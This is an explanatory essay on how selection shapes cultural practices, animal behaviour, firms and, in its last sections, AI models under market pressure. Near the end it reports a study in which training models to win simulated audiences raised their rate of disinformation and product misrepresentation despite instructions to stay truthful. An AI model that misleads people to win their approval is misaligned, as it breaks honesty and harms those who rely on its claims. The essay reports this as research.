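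The chance to earn money, like hunger, can lead people to soak cassava for less time. Thorkild Tylleskär and colleagues reported in 1992 that families in Bandundu, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had shortened the soaking after a new road made it profitable to sell cassava in the capital. Like Henrich's imagined mother, they saved time immediately but didn't see the harm until later.

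Some of the harm is even harder to see. According to *Children’s cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide*, children in konzo areas perform worse on cognitive tests than children elsewhere, even if they don't have the disease. Parents would have no obvious reason to blame the porridge, and if every family in a village eats the same food, they have no healthier neighbours to copy.

### Forbidden fish in Fiji

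Ciguatera, a poison from microbes that live on seaweed, builds up in large reef fish. It causes pain and burning skin, sometimes for months, and can harm a fetus or reach a baby through breast milk. Nobody can detect it in a fish without a laboratory, and most fish of the dangerous species carry too little to cause illness. *The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) reports on three villages on Yasawa Island, Fiji, where 58 per cent of a random sample of adults remembered at least one poisoning. Custom there forbids pregnant women to eat moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle. For each of these taboos, the share of mothers who reported it was nearly 90 per cent or more.

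The researchers interviewed 75 women about 269 pregnancies and estimated that the yearly chance of fish poisoning was 7.0 per cent in ordinary adult life, 4.3 per cent during pregnancy and 2.7 per cent during breastfeeding. That is a reduction of about 39 per cent during pregnancy and 60 per cent during breastfeeding. The researchers claim only 30 per cent for pregnancy, which matches the reduction in the last 28 weeks. This figure is fairer because many women avoid all fish in the first three months, when the smell disgusts them.

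The women spent an average of 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. Over that time, they would average about 0.5 poisonings each at the ordinary rate and about 0.25 at the lower rates. If the taboos explain the whole difference, they prevent about one poisoning for every four women over a lifetime of childbearing, an effect no woman could discover from her own experience.

In the study's supplement, *Adaptive Taboos*, Henrich and Henrich report that women agree the forbidden fish harm the baby but disagree about how. About two thirds of mothers could name a case or two of such harm, but many named the same few incidents, with different details. No one would have learned to avoid rock cod, shark or red snapper from those incidents alone.

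Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that the lower rates don't prove that the taboos work. Almost every woman kept them, so there was no comparison group, and pregnant women may be careful in other ways. The danger is also less hidden than in the cassava case. Villagers have a category of "poison fish" that includes barracuda, red snapper, rock cod and moray eel, the four kinds they most often blamed for their own illnesses. Someone who knows that a fish can make an adult ill doesn't need an inherited taboo to keep it from a pregnant woman. This explains the taboos on sharks and turtles less well, since villagers don't count them as poison fish but still forbid them in pregnancy.

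### Copying, conformity and the death of groups

Copying people who are doing well can spread useful practices, but it is dangerous when a practice causes delayed harm. A mother who shortens her cassava processing has more free time than her neighbours, and her children stay healthy for years, so young women who copy the most successful mothers will copy her shortcut. Copying old people is safer, because their health reflects decades of their diet. In the two Fijian villages where Henrich and Henrich studied reputations, the women whom others named as "wise women" tended to be older and to be known for their knowledge of medicinal plants.

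Most mothers said they had learned the taboos within the family, and only 4 per cent mentioned direct experience. In those two villages, 23 per cent also mentioned wise women, and 31 per cent other elders. Even occasional advice from such people can restore much of the knowledge that families fail to pass on. Suppose each daughter has a 5 per cent chance of failing to learn a taboo from her mother. After twenty generations, only 36 per cent of women would still keep it. If a third of daughters also consult a wise woman who knows the taboo, the share levels off at about 91 per cent. This works only if the women with the best reputations do know more.

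The third village offers a possible test. A luxury hotel employs about three quarters of its adults, and none of its mothers mentioned learning from wise women. Henrich and Henrich suspect that villagers there have begun to admire business success instead. If so, they expect the village's taboos to move away from the useful pattern over the next few generations.

Conformity, or copying the majority, preserves whatever is already common. Suppose 80 per cent of adults follow a practice, and each learner asks three of them at random and does what most of them do. About 90 per cent of learners will then follow it. If only 20 per cent of adults follow it, about 10 per cent of learners will. Conformity can protect an old precaution from being forgotten, but it makes a new one hard to establish.

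A practice can also spread because groups that lack it disappear. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used anthropologists' records from New Guinea to estimate how fast this could happen. Depending on the region, between about 2 and 31 per cent of groups disappeared in each generation of 25 years. Members of a defeated group usually scattered and joined relatives elsewhere. The researchers concluded that a single trait that benefits the group would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

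The 9.2/s rule gives a similar answer. If only groups without the trait disappear, and copies of groups with it replace them, the trait takes about 600 years to spread from 1 to 99 per cent of groups at the highest extinction rate and more than 10,000 years at the lowest. These assumptions favour the trait's spread, because groups also disappear for reasons unrelated to the trait.

Groups can change much faster by copying each other. Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy* (2019) quotes Henrich's account of a New Guinea village whose leaders decided to copy how a more successful people raised pigs. They adopted a package of rules, including singing to the pigs, feeding them more and gossiping less. Pig production rose in the short term, and nobody tried to find out which rules were responsible. Useless rules can spread along with useful ones in such a package, like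 a correlated trait. The village could also count its pigs within a few seasons, so it had much better feedback than people who eat cassava get.

### Better wheels without better theories

In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether people can improve a design they don't understand. French university students adjusted four weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a one-metre track as quickly as possible. Each student had five attempts, then passed on the last two designs and their speeds to the next person in a chain of five. Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first student to 146 for the fifth. The maximum was about 154.

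The students then looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students in the chains averaged 4.6 correct predictions and the last averaged 4.5, so the students' understanding had not improved, even though the wheels had.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved no faster. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and on where its centre of mass lies. Just over half of the inherited theories covered only one of these factors. Students who inherited such a theory understood that factor better and the other one worse, apparently because they built wheels that followed the theory and seldom saw the other factor's effect.

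In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the researcher Olivier Morin praises the experiment but argues that imperfect understanding still counts as understanding. The students did not move the weights at random, and they avoided arrangements that would have made the wheel worse in every respect. Derex and colleagues accept that intelligence plays some part.

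The experiment has a more serious limitation as evidence about hidden harms, because each student learned the wheel's exact speed within about half a minute. It shows that people can improve something without understanding it when feedback is quick and precise. A cook who has to wait twenty years to learn whether her bread is safe has no comparable measurement to pass on.

### Remembering a wave, forgetting a flood

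In 1907 a tsunami killed a large part of the population of Simeulue, an island off Sumatra. The survivors called it *smong*, and islanders passed down the word in stories and songs, with the instruction to run to the hills if the sea draws back after a strong earthquake. On 26 December 2004, an earthquake near the island caused a tsunami that killed well over 100,000 people in the province of Aceh. On Simeulue, seven of about 78,000 people died. The wave reached the village of Langi about eight minutes after the shaking and destroyed it, but its roughly 800 residents had already climbed to safety.

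Hills close to the villages made escape easier, so the story wasn't the only reason people survived. Simeulue is also famous because its tradition worked, and there is no such story from places that forgot an old tsunami. Still, a warning from grandparents and great-grandparents did lead people to act correctly in a situation that few of them had ever faced. The survivors of 1907 knew what had happened and told their children, so selection among groups had little to do with it.

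Memory of floods along the Vltava, a river in what is now the Czech Republic, faded much faster. In 2019 Václav Fanta and colleagues published a study of 1,293 settlements founded in the river's basin over nine centuries, during which there were seven extreme floods. For about one generation after each flood, people founded new settlements in safer places, but in the second generation they settled closer to the river again. The researchers concluded that flood memory depends on living witnesses.

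The difference may be how much people must give up for each precaution between disasters. Remembering to run after an earthquake takes no sacrifice until the ground shakes, and smaller earthquakes give parents a reason to repeat the story. A family that stays off the flood plain gives up good soil and easy transport every year. Populations of bacteria likewise lose protection faster when it burdens them than when it doesn't. But evidence from a single island isn't enough to establish this explanation, and the lore had to last through only one interval of 97 years.

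### Harmful traditions

Cultures also preserve practices that injure people. European doctors bled the sick for about two thousand years. In 2015 Helena Miton, Nicolas Claidière and Hugo Mercier showed that many unrelated cultures also bled the sick, and argued that people everywhere find it intuitive to let something bad out of the body.

A doctor could easily have believed that bleeding worked. Suppose 80 per cent of patients recover without treatment and 75 per cent recover if he bleeds them. He would see most of the patients he bled get better, and he would need records of about 1,100 patients who were bled and 1,100 who were not to have a good chance of detecting the harm. Around 1830 the French physician Pierre Louis counted cases. Of 77 patients with pneumonia, 44 per cent of those bled in the first four days died, compared with 25 per cent of those bled later. The numbers were small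 and the groups may have differed, but few doctors before him had made such a comparison.

Taboos can multiply for a similar reason. A woman whose baby is born with a deformity may blame something she ate, and her friends may then avoid that food. Each misfortune can add a taboo, and nobody wants to risk testing the old ones. In a 1960 study, Jørgen Ruud recorded more than 600 taboos in Madagascar. In the Fijian villages, 37 per cent of women also avoided octopus during pregnancy and about a fifth avoided freshwater eel, although neither carries the poison. Henrich and Henrich attribute such mistakes to habits of thought that are useful on average, such as assuming that a freshwater eel resembles a moray.

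Researchers can also see usefulness where there is none. Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman studied 4,578 traditional recipes and found that people in hot countries use more spices that kill bacteria, which Henrich took as a sign of cultural adaptation. In 2021 Lindell Bromham and colleagues analysed 33,750 recipes from 70 cuisines. After accounting for neighbouring and related cultures sharing recipes and climates, they found that temperature did not explain spice use.

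### Are cultures selected strongly enough?

Gwern argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that such errors are normal, because cultures rarely die out and their survival has little to do with any one of their thousands of practices. He cites how much folk medicine varies between nearby places, and in one place over a few centuries, as evidence of how quickly practices change. He accepts that farming traditions are often fairly good, because farmers get regular feedback and causes are relatively simple. Traditional medicine lacks those advantages, and he thinks hardly any of it works beyond simple treatments such as setting broken bones.

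His argument is strong if selection acts only through the death of groups. Suppose belief in a useful herb lowers a group's chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point per generation. By the 9.2/s rule, the belief would take about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread. If even 1 per cent of believing groups lost the belief each generation, it would never spread.

Henrich and other researchers reply that most cultural selection doesn't require groups to die out. People choose whom to copy many times in their lives, and groups imitate or absorb one another. Copying doesn't have to be exact either, because learners who keep returning to the best available teachers can correct errors, as in the example of the wise women. These researchers also accept that harmful practices spread, so part of the dispute is about how common the useful ones are, which Gwern frames as whether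 the glass is 1 per cent full or 99 per cent empty.

The reply deals with the speed of selection better than with poor feedback. Copying successful people spreads a better practice only if the people who have it are noticeably more successful. In Fiji, avoiding one poisoning for every four women would barely change which mothers appear to have the healthiest children. Small differences can add up over many generations, but only if learners notice them on average and other influences don't outweigh them. Visible poisonings among adults are a more plausible source for most of the taboos. The part of the cassava method that prevents only slow poisoning remains the better candidate for protection that nobody understood, although nobody observed how it arose.

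### Fewer cultures, less selection

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that selection once kept cultures well adapted but thinks it has now largely stopped. He argues that three centuries ago the world had a great many small peasant cultures, and famine, disease and war often destroyed those with bad customs. Trade, travel and mass media have since merged them into a few very large cultures, which are too rich and secure to fail often. Their values also change faster, partly because activists campaign to change them. Hanson calls the result cultural drift, by which he means any change that selection doesn't guide, whether deliberate or by chance.

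His main evidence is that birth rates have fallen below the level that keeps a population stable. Boyd and Richerson had already suggested that copying prestigious people could cause such a fall, because those who spend years on education and careers gain more influence and have fewer children. But falling birth rates are one trend with several possible causes, such as cheap contraception and the cost of housing, and people may reasonably want fewer children than selection would favour.

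Other work in cultural evolution gives reasons to doubt that larger cultures adapt less well. Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna argue that large, connected populations invent more, because more people can combine and improve one another's ideas. Families, cities and firms within a large culture still differ, and people can copy the better ones or move to them. Hanson agrees that this works for technology and business methods, which one firm can change alone. He worries about norms that a whole society shares, because a family that departs from them loses standing even if its choice would serve everyone better in the long run. Such norms include when to marry and what earns respect.

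Hanson expects selection to resume through small, insular groups that have many children, such as the Amish, a Christian community in North America that limits its use of modern technology. There are about 400,000 Amish, and their population doubles roughly every twenty years. At that rate, it would match the present population of the United States in about two centuries, if most of their children continue to stay in the community.

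## What happens to selected competence when the world changes?

Hanson worries that cultures now change too quickly for selection to correct them. A population can also do badly if it stays the same while its environment changes. A trait that selection favoured in the old environment may fail in the new one, which biologists call mismatch.

Female mayflies, for example, have to lay their eggs on water. They find it by looking for horizontally polarised light, whose waves vibrate mainly from side to side, because calm water reflects light of this kind. Dry asphalt reflects it too, often more strongly. In 1998 György Kriska and colleagues reported that mayflies in Hungary were mating above roads and laying their eggs on the asphalt, where the eggs die.

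For millions of years, mayflies could reliably find water by looking for polarised light. A mayfly that also checked whether the surface was wet would have left no more offspring than the others, and fewer if checking took time. If checking slowed growth by 1 per cent a generation, the 9.2/s rule implies that checkers would fall from 99 to 1 per cent of the population in about 920 generations. Because selection responds only to past conditions, it can keep a shortcut and remove the safeguard long before the shortcut becomes fatal.

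### A target that keeps moving

If the environment changes slowly enough, selection may be able to keep up. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande modelled this in 1993, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch developed the model in 1995. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, explain how it works. The best value of some trait, such as the date on which a bird lays its eggs, moves by a fixed amount k each generation. At first the population is close to the best value, so selection is weak and the population falls behind. Selection gets stronger as the gap widens, until the average trait moves as fast as the best value does. The population then follows at a constant distance, for which *Eco‐evolutionary community turnover following environmental change* gives Lynch and Lande's formula:

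lag = kV / V_G

V is larger when a poor match to the environment does less harm. V_G is the variance that offspring inherit, which is the trait's total variance multiplied by its heritability.

Let r be the growth rate (in logarithms, per generation) of a population whose average is at the best value. A lag of d reduces growth to roughly r − d²/2V. Growth therefore stops when the best value moves at the critical rate

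k_c = V_G √(2r/V)

Suppose a trait has a standard deviation of 1 and a heritability of 0.4, V is 20, and r is 0.4. A well-matched population then grows by about half each generation. If the best value moves by 0.04 standard deviations a generation, the population trails it by 2 standard deviations and still grows by 35 per cent a generation. If it moves by 0.08, the population trails by 4 and stops growing. If it moves by 0.1, the gap widens to 5 and the population shrinks by a fifth each generation until it dies out.

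A population with lower heritability can't keep up with as fast a change. If heritability in the example fell from 0.4 to 0.1, the critical rate would fall from 0.08 to 0.02. Weaker selection (a larger V) also lowers the critical rate, because the population falls further behind the best value before selection becomes strong enough to move it. Quadrupling V halves the critical rate. Very strong selection doesn't help either, because it kills too many members for ordinary differences between them. Mistakes in long-range strategy often do little harm at first, so selection against them is probably weak.

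Kopp and Matuszewski point out that a population in this model usually dies out because all its members, including the best of them, have become badly suited to the environment, rather than for lack of variety. By contrast, after a sudden change the population can shrink for a while and recover once it has adapted. During one drought, average beak size in a population of Darwin's finches rose by 0.66 standard deviations, but 85 per cent of the birds died.

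The usual estimate of the critical rate is about 0.1 standard deviations a generation. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* (Pagel, Gardner and Meade, 2025) puts it at 0.02 to 0.04 or less. The researchers simulated 120,000 populations of 1,000 organisms, with heritabilities and mutation rates typical of wild species. About 5 per cent of the populations kept up with the change for 240,000 generations, and half died out within 141. These survival figures depend heavily on the speeds of change the researchers chose, some of which exceeded two standard deviations a generation. Their estimate of the critical rate depends less on those speeds, and it agrees with Bürger and Lynch's formula.

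At 0.03 standard deviations a generation, a population takes 33 generations to move by one standard deviation, which would be more than four centuries for firms that last 13 years on average. But managers can change a firm's habits during its lifetime, and many animals can adjust too, as great tits do by laying earlier in warm springs. Pagel and colleagues cite a model in which great tits that adjust could cope with warming of almost 0.5°C a year, while birds that couldn't adjust would cope with only 0.028°C. The world is warming by about 0.02°C a year. Pagel and colleagues doubt the higher figure because the model assumes that adjusting has no downside and works equally well in conditions that no great tit has experienced.

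They also warn that a steadily changing species may still be falling further behind each year, and that its numbers can then collapse abruptly.

### When a signal becomes less reliable

The ability to adjust can become a weakness. In *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change* (2015), Botero, Weissing and colleagues simulated populations of 5,000 organisms whose insulation had to match a changing temperature. They varied how fast the temperature changed and how well an advance signal predicted the temperature, as day length predicts the season.

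After 50,000 generations, the populations had evolved responses that depended on how reliable the signals were and how fast conditions changed. Organisms adjusted their insulation throughout their lives where signals were reliable and change was fast, but only once, while growing up, where change was somewhat slower. Where signals were poor and change was fast, they hedged, either by always growing medium insulation or by having some offspring with thick insulation and some with thin. Where signals were poor but change was very slow, the average inherited insulation followed the temperature, as in Lynch and Lande's model.

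The researchers then changed the conditions and ran the simulations for another 1,000 generations. Populations often coped with large changes if their old kind of response still suited the new conditions, but small changes that required a different kind of response often wiped them out. In one case, predictability fell from 0.3 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference hard to see in a graph of signals and temperatures. Organisms that had evolved to follow the signal kept following it, and their numbers began to fall at once. To survive, a population had to stop responding to the signal and evolve a suitable fixed level of insulation, which required changes in several genes. Most populations died out before the necessary mutations occurred.

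A company that orders stock according to sales forecasts could face the same problem. If its forecasts become slightly less accurate than guessing the long-run average, it loses money by following them, though its managers may see nothing unusual in the market. We can't tell from the simulations how common such thresholds are. Botero and colleagues found that where the thresholds lie depends on how much fitness organisms lose by adjusting, and that organisms with few offspring are more vulnerable.

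### Tame lizards and attractive forests

Darwin noticed that animals on remote islands often let people walk right up to them. He thought they had lost the habit of fleeing because they had few predators, and fleeing takes energy and interrupts feeding. Cooper, Pyron and Garland (2014), in *Island tameness*, tested this with data on 66 lizard species from studies in which a researcher walked towards lizards at a steady pace and recorded how close he got before they ran. After allowing for body size and walking speed, island species let people come closer than mainland species did, and lizards on islands further from the mainland let people come closer still. Among island species, body size, walking speed and distance from the mainland together explained about 65 per cent of the variation in how close people could get.

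Remote islands tend to have fewer predators, but the comparison used distance and did not count predators. In *Evolution of antipredator behavior in an island lizard species, Podarcis erhardii* (2015), Brock, Bednekoff and colleagues did count the kinds of predator. They approached 913 wall lizards of one species on 37 Aegean islands and at one site on the Greek mainland. Rising seas had cut the islands off from a larger landmass at different times. Lizards generally let people come closer where there were fewer kinds of predator. On islands cut off directly from land rich in predators, they also let people come closer the longer the island had been isolated. Their readiness to shed their tails, another defence, depended on current predators but not on the length of isolation, so different defences can fade at different speeds. Lizards can also learn from experience, and neither study shows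 how much of the tameness is inherited.

Tameness saves a lizard effort, but it makes the lizard easy prey once people introduce cats. According to *What Need for Speed?* (2025), feral cats have caused at least 48 known extinctions of island species. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* (2024) cites an estimate that 95 per cent of bird and mammal extinctions since 1500 took place on islands. Small populations and lost habitat also make island species vulnerable, so tameness can't explain all of these extinctions.

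Island life does not always make animals tame. In *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards*, researchers chased lizards on seven islands and a nearby peninsula. About 58 per cent escaped on the islands, compared with 14 per cent on the peninsula. The researchers suggest that scientists collecting specimens may have made the island lizards warier.

In an ecological trap, animals prefer the habitat where they do worse. Bruce Robertson and Richard Hutto reported a case in 2007 in the olive-sided flycatcher, a North American bird that breeds in recently burned forest. Forest where loggers have removed only some of the trees looks similar. The flycatchers preferred the logged forest, but their nests succeeded about half as often there, probably because it had more nest predators.

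A trap can do more damage than an equally poor habitat that animals avoid. Suppose each bird leaves 1.2 successors in good forest and 0.6 in bad. If a fifth of the birds settle in the bad forest, the population grows by 8 per cent a generation. If its appearance attracts half of them, the population shrinks by 10 per cent. Robertson and Hutto reviewed the research in 2006 and found few well-supported cases, partly because identifying a trap requires measuring both preference and breeding success.

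### Lessons from old rivals

A firm's environment changes partly because its rivals improve. In 1996 William Barnett and Morten Hansen studied this process among Illinois banks. They called it "Red Queen" evolution, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. When one bank responds to competition by improving its service, its rivals have to improve theirs, and so on.

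Banks that had recently faced more competition were less likely to fail, but competition in the distant past made failure more likely. Barnett and Hansen's explanation was that what banks had learned from the older competition no longer applied. The removal of weaker banks can't easily explain the result on its own, because it should have left survivors that were stronger than average. Barnett and Hansen's explanation requires banks to keep their habits for a long time, which is plausible given that banks that did badly in 1998 tended to do badly again ten years later.

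Past success makes managers less likely to abandon a strategy that has stopped working. Pino Audia, Edwin Locke and Ken Smith (2000) studied American airlines and trucking companies before and after deregulation, which ended most government control of prices and routes around 1980. The companies that had done best before deregulation changed their strategies least afterward, and those that kept their old strategies performed worse.

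The same researchers also asked people to run a simulated business whose market changed radically. Those who had done well before the change were more satisfied, more confident in their strategy, and asked for less information from critics. Their confidence was reasonable until the market changed, but then became harmful because it discouraged them from looking for signs of the change.

### Can selection build readiness for surprises?

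Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that selection can prepare organisms even for new kinds of surprise. They focus on Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which people can't assign probabilities to what may happen, often because nobody has thought of it. Their main example is the zebra mussel, which travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes of North America in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread rapidly through waters where none of its ancestors had lived.

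They attribute this robustness to four features of evolution. Lineages have to survive over immense periods with no endpoint. New variants keep appearing, and each is in effect a different bet about the future. Every species also keeps creating unexpected challenges for others, as when a predator evolves a faster way to hunt. Finally, evolution can alter any part of an organism, including how it learns and what kinds of variation its descendants can have.

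Developers of AI systems, by contrast, usually collect problems, try to imagine others, train a system on all of them and release it into a world that keeps changing. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, the usual formula multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts 0.004 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a disaster that far away has almost no effect on training. Even methods meant to teach a system how to learn usually use a range of tasks that the researchers chose.

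Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that larger models have generalised surprisingly well and that the failures of current systems are "a moving target". Their examples of fragile systems date from January 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about today's systems. Their argument about evolution depends instead on whether surviving past surprises helps with new ones.

Lineages that survive several shocks are prepared for the next one only if the traits that helped before help again. Spare fuel, an example from Lehman and colleagues, helps an aircraft both in a storm and when a runway closes, whereas a flood wall helps only in a flood. Past shocks therefore have to be varied enough to favour general precautions over specific ones. They also have to be frequent enough that competition doesn't remove those precautions between shocks, since spare fuel adds weight to every ordinary flight.

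Evidence from wallabies suggests that living with one predator can maintain a general defence that also works against others. Daniel Blumstein and colleagues found that tammar wallabies on Australia's Kangaroo Island, which still has eagles, were alarmed by a stuffed fox, although no foxes live there. In New Zealand, the same species lost its defences after about 130 years without predators. Lizards on the Spanish island of Menorca show that such protection has limits. According to *From tameness to wariness*, the native species ignores the scent of snakes, and it disappeared from the main island after people introduced new predators. One introduced lizard species reacts to the scent of a snake that hunts it, but another doesn't. The researchers couldn't tell whether the native lizard had lost this reaction or never had it.

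Variety can also do harm. Barnett and Hansen found that banks were more likely to fail if they had competed with many different generations of rivals, apparently because what they had learned from one group conflicted with what they needed against another.

Zebra mussels are weaker evidence for general robustness than they seem. The Great Lakes were new to them, but still had fresh water, hard surfaces and plankton to eat. They are also famous because they succeeded. In 1996, Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed a rule of thumb that about one in ten species introduced into the wild establishes itself, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. Later studies found much higher rates for vertebrates, but many introductions still fail.

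In 1973 Leigh Van Valen compared fossil groups and found that, within a group, the chance of extinction hardly depended on how long a species or genus had existed. If lineages became more robust with every surprise they survived, old ones should have died out less often than young ones. Later researchers have found exceptions, with older lineages dying out less often in some cases and more often in others. Lehman and colleagues themselves mention the trilobites, sea animals that flourished for more than 200 million years before they declined, partly because of better-adapted competitors and predators such as early jawed fish.

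David Jablonski's 1986 study of fossil clams and snails comes closer to testing how selected traits fare in an unprecedented event. In ordinary times before the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, a genus was more likely to survive if it had many species, if its individual species were widespread, or if their larvae fed while drifting in the sea. None of these traits helped in the mass extinction. A genus was more likely to survive it only if its species together covered a large part of the world, even if each lived in a small area.

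## What does the market select for among AI systems, and how fast?

AI companies replace their products within months, whereas mass extinctions are millions of years apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By Epoch AI's count, the top-scoring model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader kept its place for about seven weeks. If a buyer waited for a year of results before choosing a model, about seven newer models would have taken the lead by then.

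This turnover shows how quickly developers produce better models. Revenue is a better guide to how strongly buyers prefer one model to another.

### From one seventh to half in under two years

AI companies usually report revenue as a yearly run rate, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. At the start of 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, had a run rate of about $1 billion, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had one of about $6 billion. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's had passed $65 billion, a source told Reuters. Reports in August put OpenAI's run rate at more than $40 billion, and in late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's run rate at nearly $70 billion.

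The selection strength, s, is the yearly rise in the logarithm of the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's. If OpenAI's run rate was $40 billion in the summer, this ratio rose from 1/6 to 65/40 in 19 months, and s is about 1.4 a year. If OpenAI's run rate was $70 billion in September, s is about 1.0. This lower estimate may be too low, because it compares Anthropic's July revenue with OpenAI's September revenue. By the 9.2/s rule, a company with this advantage would go from 1 to 99 per cent of the two companies' combined revenue in seven to nine years. The same change took 170 years in the earlier example of firms with cash reserves.

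These figures are rough because nobody has audited them, some come from anonymous sources, and the companies may count sales through partners differently. They also compare companies rather than traits. Anthropic may have grown faster because its models wrote better code, its sales staff chose better customers, or it obtained more computing power. With only two companies, no statistical method can separate these causes.

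Much of this growth came from new spending, and buyers seem to switch models more readily than they switch suppliers. In mid-2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical managers at companies that use AI. Over the previous year, 11 per cent had switched supplier, 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier and 23 per cent had changed nothing. OpenRouter, which gives programmers access to many companies' models, reported later that year that even its most loyal groups of users shrank quickly. About 40 per cent of those who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 still used it five months later.

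Ordinary users have been similarly willing to switch chatbots. In an experiment reported in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people made decisions, most of them after talking to a chatbot. When offered a choice of chatbot for a later decision, people asked for the same one 65 per cent of the time.

### Exact copies, few lineages

A computer can copy an AI model perfectly, whereas firms copy one another's habits badly. A model is a very large file of numbers, and every customer gets the same numbers, so a trait that wins customers reaches all of them unchanged. Traits pass less reliably from one model to the next, because developers change the training data and methods and may remove a trait without intending to.

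The number of independent lineages is also small. To compare their chatbots with the rest of the market, Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models, but these came from only eight companies. A million copies of one model share the same faults, so for selection they are closer to one trial than to a million.

Luck therefore matters a good deal even when selection is strong. Selection reliably overcomes drift only when the advantage per generation, multiplied by the number of lineages, is well above 1. If s is 1 a year and eight companies each replace their main model every three months, the advantage is 0.25 per generation and the product is only 2.

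Having few lineages also makes it hard for selection to separate one trait from another. If a company gains customers because its models write good code, everything else about those models spreads too, including how they advise people on twenty-year plans, which is then a correlated trait. Buyers could in time favour models that combine good code with good long-range advice over those that combine it with bad advice, but the better combination may not exist among eight lineages, as it would among thousands.

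### A market that charged for words

In real markets, too many things change at once to show which trait buyers are selecting. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) therefore built markets in which agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Each market had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large language model (LLM) like those behind ChatGPT. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), without a calculator.

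Every agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined an agent 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) the agent wrote. Agents went bankrupt if their balance fell below zero. The program replaced each bankrupt agent by picking one of the five most profitable survivors at random and having Claude write a variation of that survivor's prompt.

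The agents had no memory, and nobody told them the rules or whether their answers were right. The model that rewrote the prompts didn't know the rules either. So no agent could learn from its results or work out how to stay in business.

At first the agents answered 37 per cent of problems correctly and wrote about 310 tokens each. The average agent lost about 210 units a round in either market, which would bankrupt it in the fifth round. To break even, it had to answer 80 per cent of problems correctly in the first market or write no more than 100 tokens in the second.

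In the market that fined errors, accuracy rose to 94 per cent by the last round, averaged over ten runs, and agents wrote 443 tokens. In the market that charged for tokens, agents wrote only 160, and accuracy fell to 10 per cent. No rule in the second market favoured wrong answers, but the model does such sums much better when it writes out its working, so prompts that saved tokens also produced mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents in the study, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82. Surviving prompts in the second market included "You are a silent calculator", while those in the first told agents to work step by step and check their results.

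Selection also took few bankruptcies, with about 19 agents failing in a typical run of the market with fines, compared with 3,100 firms in the cash-reserve example. Selection had two advantages here that it lacks for long-range strategy: every agent faced a test in every round, and a few words in a prompt could greatly change an agent's accuracy.

Rewriting prompts might have changed the agents without any selection, so Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third version with no money. In each round the program replaced two random agents with altered copies of others, also chosen at random. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent and tokens from 310 to 383. Neither change was statistically significant with only ten runs, but Claude may tend to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them. If so, the rewriting caused part of the rise to 94 per cent. The fall to 10 per cent is stronger evidence of selection,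 because it went against any such tendency. The researchers attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection, but not the rise in tokens in the market with fines for errors.

In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, all the final agents descended from a single founder. This never happened in the version without money. Any other quirk in that founder's prompt could have spread along with its brevity.

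Pilgrim and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration that this can happen, but it is narrow. They used one model and one kind of problem, and they adjusted the number of agents and rounds in a pilot. The agents never interacted. They also didn't test a market that penalized both errors and token use. Many real customers in effect penalize both, and those who checked the sums would soon drop a service that got nine in ten wrong.

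The researchers are concerned about work that customers can't or don't check. Long-range advice is an extreme case, because a company sees its token bill every month but may wait ten years to learn whether the advice was good. If careful strategic reasoning takes more tokens, as careful arithmetic does, price competition could reduce its quality long before any customer noticed.

### Persuading people who can't check

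Selection can favour false claims where customers judge an answer by how convincing it sounds. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another language model played twenty audience members, who each read two competing messages and chose one. The researchers then trained each model on the winning messages. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

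This is learning within one model rather than selection among many, but the training kept winning messages and discarded losing ones whether or not they were true. The training instructions told the models to stay truthful. After the second kind of training, Qwen's social media posts beat the untrained model's 57.5 per cent of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Llama's sales pitches won 55.9 per cent of the time, and the share misrepresenting the product rose from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent.

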